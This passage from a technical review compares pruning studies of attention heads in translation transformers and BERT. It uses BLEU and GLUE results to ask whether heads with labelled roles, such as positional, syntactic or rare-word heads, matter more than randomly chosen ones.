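| Heads left | Gates | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 75 (gates), 72 (random) | +0.02 | +0.29 |
| 58 | −0.24 | −0.15 |
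| 36 | −0.54 | −0.87 |
| 26 (gates), 27 (random) | −0.70 | −1.12 |

When the model kept 58 or more heads, choosing them with gates worked no better than choosing them at random. When it kept 36 or fewer, choosing with gates lost 0.3 to 0.4 BLEU less than choosing at random. Differences this small between two laboratories are weak evidence, but it would make sense for the choice to matter more when few heads remain.

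Even the advantage under heavy pruning may not come from the choice of heads. Gates close while the model trains, which gives the other weights time to adjust, whereas Budhraja and colleagues did all their pruning in one step. Behnke and Heafield considered it too drastic to remove most heads at once, because the remaining heads may have to take over the roles of the missing ones, so they pruned in small rounds.

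### Keeping heads in the layers that seemed important

Budhraja and colleagues next tried to use earlier findings about where important heads are. In one layout, they kept more self-attention heads in the lower layers and more encoder-decoder heads in the upper layers. In the other, they did the reverse.

| Heads removed | More heads in "important" layers | Reverse |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 29.62 | 29.43 |
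| 40% | 29.17 | 29.57 |
| 50% | 29.01 | 29.35 |
| 60% | 28.99 | 28.78 |
| 75% | 28.48 | 28.35 |

The layout expected to be better won three times out of five but scored 0.04 BLEU lower on average. So after retraining, using this knowledge to choose the layout gave no overall benefit.

The test wasn't entirely fair to Voita and colleagues, though, because they had reported this pattern for the decoder, and Budhraja and colleagues applied it to the encoder as well. In Behnke and Heafield's pruned model, most of the surviving encoder heads were in the upper layers, so the encoder part of the "important" layout may have been reversed.

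### Keeping the kinds of attention that seemed important

Budhraja and colleagues ran another test using the head counts from Voita and colleagues' pruned models, such as 14, 31 and 30. They gave the smallest number to a different kind of attention each time. The last column shows their results for random pruning across the whole model, with almost the same number of heads.

| Heads left | Fewest in encoder self-attention | Fewest in encoder-decoder attention | Fewest in decoder self-attention | Random across the model |
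|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 28.96 | 29.00 | 29.13 | 29.38 |
| 58 | 28.48 | 28.78 | 28.48 | 28.94 |
| 36 | 27.95 | 27.96 | 28.04 | 28.22 |
| 26 | 27.24 | 26.95 | 27.83 | 27.97 |

In Budhraja and colleagues' results, the layout with the fewest encoder heads, which is the one the gates produced, never scored highest, although they write that every layout did at least once. With 26 heads left, it scored 0.6 BLEU below the layout with the most encoder heads.

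Random pruning across the model did better than all three layouts in every row. A random choice leaves roughly equal numbers of each kind, so an even spread may be safer than favouring any of them. (The labels of the second and third layouts may be swapped. Voita and colleagues list decoder self-attention before encoder-decoder attention, and Budhraja and colleagues use the same numbers but name the kinds in a different order.)

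### Random pruning in BERT

Budhraja and colleagues tested BERT-base on four of the larger GLUE tasks, leaving out several small ones because their results are unstable. After pruning, they fine-tuned the model for 10 epochs. Removing a random half of the heads lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on average, and removing 90% lowered it by 7 points.

Choosing heads carefully seems to help BERT more than it helps the translation models. BERT scored 78.9% on MultiNLI with about 29 randomly chosen heads left. With 24 heads left, it scored 81.0% using Li and colleagues' trained gates and 81.5% using their fixed-number method. The two groups used different halves of the validation data and different training procedures, but a two-point gap in favour of the model with fewer heads is hard to dismiss.

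Budhraja and colleagues also removed all the heads from whole layers. They found no consistent difference between pruning the top and bottom layers, but in 14 of 16 comparisons, pruning middle layers was worse than pruning the same number of layers from the two ends. They conclude that BERT's middle layers are harder to prune.

That comparison mixes up the layers' position with how they are grouped, because the middle layers form one unbroken block, while layers taken from both ends form two smaller blocks. The table separates these effects by averaging accuracy over the four tasks.

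| Layers without heads | Top block | Bottom block | Middle block | Half from each end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 87.2% | 87.0% | 86.4% | 88.3% |
| 8 | 85.1% | 85.0% | 85.2% | 86.4% |

Removing the heads from the middle block of layers lowers accuracy slightly more than removing them from other unbroken blocks when the blocks are six layers long, and slightly less when they are eight. The damage therefore seems to come mainly from losing the heads in many adjacent layers. Removing as many heads as in the six-layer case, but at random across all layers, left accuracy at 89.0%, higher than any of the block removals did.

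Finally, Budhraja and colleagues checked whether some heads compensate more than others for the pruned ones. During fine-tuning on MultiNLI, the average change in the attention weights differed by less than 10% between any two layers. They infer that the compensation is spread evenly. But one head could take on a new role without its weights changing more than any other head's, because the size of a change doesn't measure its effect.

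### What random pruning leaves untested

All these experiments vary the positions of the remaining heads, but not their functions. Random pruning also keeps some specialised heads. When 60% of the heads are removed at random, even a role performed by only one head has a 40% chance of surviving. A model could therefore score well after random pruning and still need specialised heads.

The models with one head per layer are harder to reconcile with Voita and colleagues' findings. Each of their own four models had a single rare-word head in the first encoder layer. If Budhraja and colleagues' models had one too, a random choice would keep it only one time in eight. Yet these models lost less than 2 BLEU on average, so either they could translate nearly as well without the rare-word head or another head learned the same function.

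### Good, random and bad parts of BERT

In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) compared carefully chosen parts of BERT-base with random parts and deliberately bad ones, both before and after retraining. They ranked heads by Michel and colleagues' gradient score and extended the score to the feed-forward networks. For each GLUE task, they removed the lowest-scoring components as long as the model kept at least 90% of its original performance.

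They called the subnetwork that remained after pruning "good". The "random" subnetwork was a randomly chosen one of the same size. The "bad" subnetwork contained everything that pruning had removed, plus enough randomly chosen components that it had kept to reach that size. To retrain a subnetwork, they reset its weights to those of pre-trained BERT and fine-tuned it again. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over five random seeds.

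| Task | Full BERT | Good / random / bad, not retrained | Good / random / bad, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 84 | 76 / 64 / 60 | 80 / 79 / 80 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 93 | 84 / 69 / 62 | 87 / 89 / 86 |
| QNLI | 92 | 83 / 69 / 63 | 89 / 84 / 77 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 84 | 77 / 48 / 43 | 77 / 68 / 68 |

Without retraining, the good subnetwork scores far higher than the random and bad ones on every task. Part of this lead arises because Prasanna and colleagues chose and scored the subnetworks on the same data. Retraining removes the lead on MultiNLI and film reviews but not on the other two tasks. On MRPC, the retrained random and bad subnetworks do no better on average than always giving the more frequent answer, which scores 68%.

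An order based on gradients also preserved accuracy more reliably than a random one in BERT and three related models, as *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026) reports.

After retraining, even the bad subnetworks averaged 0.67 across the nine tasks, close to the 0.66 and 0.68 of two older recurrent networks. The bad subnetworks beat the strongest of the simple baselines only on MultiNLI, but by a large margin (80% to 68%). A randomly pruned BERT that had never been pre-trained averaged 0.52, so pre-training had left useful information even in the parts that seemed least important.

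### Smaller subnetworks give a less even result

The good and bad subnetworks share many components because most of them contain more than half of the model. If a good subnetwork has 60% of the components, the bad one has the other 40% plus a third of the good subnetwork's components, and a random one shares about 60% of the good subnetwork's components. This overlap makes it less surprising that the subnetworks perform alike after retraining.

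Prasanna and colleagues also tested much smaller subnetworks, containing only the heads and feed-forward networks that survived pruning with all five seeds. They compared these "super-survivors" with equally small sets of the components least likely to survive, and with random sets drawn from the remaining components. The table shows scores after retraining, which are correlations for CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) and STS-B (sentence similarity), and accuracy for the other tasks.

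| Task | Super-survivors | Random | Least likely to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| STS-B | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| QNLI | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| MultiNLI | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| QQP | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| SST-2 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The paper describes the other subnetworks as nearly as good on six of nine tasks. But on three of those six (MRPC, RTE and WNLI, a small pronoun task), all the subnetworks scored about as well as always giving the most frequent answer, so these results don't show whether the choice of components matters. Of the remaining six tasks, the choice hardly matters on three, matters on one, and matters enormously on two.

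These results don't isolate the effect of the heads, since the subnetworks also differ in their feed-forward networks. On STS-B, the random set may have failed because it lacked the right feed-forward networks rather than the right heads.

The choice of what to keep mattered more consistently when Prasanna and colleagues removed individual weights instead of whole components. They removed the weights closest to zero. After retraining, the good subnetwork reached 84% on MultiNLI, a random one 76% and a bad one 62%. Useful and useless weights may well be mixed inside each head, which would make whole heads differ less in usefulness than individual weights do.

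### Different seeds, different survivors

If a task required particular heads, the same heads should survive pruning in every run. Prasanna and colleagues pruned BERT five times for each task, changing only the random starting weights of its final classifier, so the heads began with the same pre-trained weights each time. They measured agreement between runs on which heads survived with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was between 0.15 and 0.32, depending on the task.

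This agreement is low. If each run keeps half the heads, a kappa of 0.15 means that two runs agree on whether to keep a head 58% of the time, and a kappa of 0.32 means 66%, compared with 50% by chance.

The gradient scores explain much of the instability, because most heads had similarly low scores and tiny differences between runs could decide which were pruned first. In *When BERT Plays The Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, an article about the study in The Gradient, Rogers proposes that either most of BERT's components are redundant or they differ in ways that the score is too crude to detect. The gap between good and random subnetworks before retraining suggests that the score partly reflects importance, but it may only separate a few important heads from a large group that it can't rank.

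### Do BERT's survivors have linguistic patterns?

Prasanna and colleagues then sorted the super-survivors' attention patterns into Kovaleva and colleagues' five classes. Only the heterogeneous class might reflect grammar, and being a super-survivor had almost no correlation with having a heterogeneous pattern (0.015). Adjusting the patterns for the size of the vectors that each head passes on raised the correlation only to 0.025.

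This result seems to contradict Voita and colleagues because the two groups count different heads as specialised. The translation study classes a head that attends to the previous token as positional, and therefore specialised, while the BERT study classes the same head's diagonal pattern as non-linguistic. According to The Gradient, diagonal patterns still made up 30–40% of the super-survivors' patterns on most tasks after the adjustment. So the zero correlation is evidence against a special role for heads that might track grammar, but has little bearing on positional heads.

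### Important to a fixed model or to one that can adapt?

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023), Wen, Liu and colleagues suggest that the studies disagree because they define importance differently. Michel and colleagues and Kovaleva and colleagues disabled heads while keeping the others fixed, and saw little connection between importance and interpretability. Voita and colleagues let the other heads adapt, and most of the heads they kept had recognisable roles.

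The two definitions can give different results. For example, an encoder might have two heads, A and B, that attend to the previous token and a third, C, that attends to rare words. Masking only A or only B doesn't change BLEU, because the other still attends to the previous token, but masking C lowers it by 1 point. C is therefore the only important head in the fixed model. If C is removed and B learns to attend to rare words during further training, the model recovers most of the lost BLEU, which shows that C was not the only head that could fill this important role.

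Wen and colleagues consider the adaptive definition more practical, since nobody trains transformers to work with a head missing. Its drawback is that, after enough adaptation, the remaining heads no longer correspond one to one with the original heads, so their roles and importance may not apply to the originals. In the example, the pruned model has a previous-token head and a rare-word head, like the original, but the rare-word head is now B.

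Prasanna and colleagues compared fixed and retrained models in a single study. On MultiNLI, the good subnetwork outscored a random one by 12 points in the fixed model but by only 1 point after retraining.

The distinction, which Wen and colleagues offer only as a conjecture, can't explain everything. Budhraja and colleagues also let the remaining heads adapt, but found little evidence that particular heads matter. But they chose the heads first and trained afterwards, whereas gates remove heads during training. With gates, a head can acquire a role while pruning is under way and survive because of that role. Pruning could therefore have produced some of the specialisation among the surviving heads.

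### Does the model work through a head's labelled role?

A head can be important for reasons its label doesn't explain. Wen and colleagues trained small transformers to copy sequences of brackets and found heads with clear patterns, such as attending only to closing brackets. These patterns don't help with copying, but the model could still copy more than 96% of the tokens correctly because information can bypass attention through the residual connections.

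In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) tested four heads in the smallest version of GPT-2. These heads attend from verbs to their subjects and meet Voita and colleagues' criterion for a syntactic head. Without retraining the model, Timkey and Linzen forced all four heads to attend to the wrong noun.

In *The woman by the window is*, for example, the heads could attend only to *window* when updating *is*. Timkey and Linzen compared the probabilities of *amused*, which suits the woman, and *dusty*, which suits the window. They scaled the result so that 1 is what the model gives after *The woman is* and 0 is what it gives after *The window is*.

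The average over such sentences fell from 0.94 to 0.72. If the model had identified the subject only through these heads, the average should have fallen below 0.5. The heads therefore have some influence, but the model must also get information about the subject in other ways.

It is less clear that the syntactic heads matter more than others. Timkey and Linzen repeated the intervention on random sets of four other heads and resampled the results 100,000 times. The random heads had a larger effect than the syntactic heads in 12% of the samples when they measured it by the pairs of words, and in 3.5% when they measured it by the probabilities of all possible next words. Only the second figure is below the 5% limit they had set for a special influence.

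The test covers 48 English sentences and one kind of grammatical relation, in a model that doesn't translate, and it changes what the heads do only at the verb. But it directly checks whether a head's attention pattern indicates its function. Pruning can't do this, because removing a head removes everything it does along with its labelled role.

### The strongest case for and against Voita and colleagues

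The penalty on the gates doesn't favour heads that people can interpret, yet the encoder ended up with heads that attend to neighbouring or grammatically related words. The decoder couldn't take over these roles because it was frozen.

The paper's best evidence comes from the unpruned model, where relevance scores had already ranked positional and syntactic heads, and the rare-word head, among the most important. Pruning, a method with different weaknesses, identified the same roles. Heads changing roles during pruning can't explain the earlier ranking. The ranking also counts against the idea that importance and interpretability are related only when heads can adapt, because the relevance scores describe a fixed model.

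However, the agreement is less independent than it looks, because Voita and colleagues looked for roles mainly among heads with high relevance. Under heavy pruning, some roles also moved to other heads, which is evidence that the roles matter rather than the particular heads that perform them.

Other experiments weaken the claim further. Encoders with fixed positional attention have no syntactic heads but translate almost as well as standard encoders, and Behnke and Heafield couldn't reproduce the small losses reported for gated pruning on English–German. Most importantly, Voita and colleagues didn't test randomly chosen heads, so nobody knows how much quality their WMT encoder would have lost if it had kept 10 random heads and received the same further training.

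The evidence that some heads have useful roles is therefore stronger than the evidence that any particular head is indispensable, and it is stronger for positional roles than for syntactic ones. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would remove the labelled heads from one copy of a model, the same number of unlabelled heads from a second, and the same number of random heads from a third. All three copies and the intact model would then get the same amount of further training.
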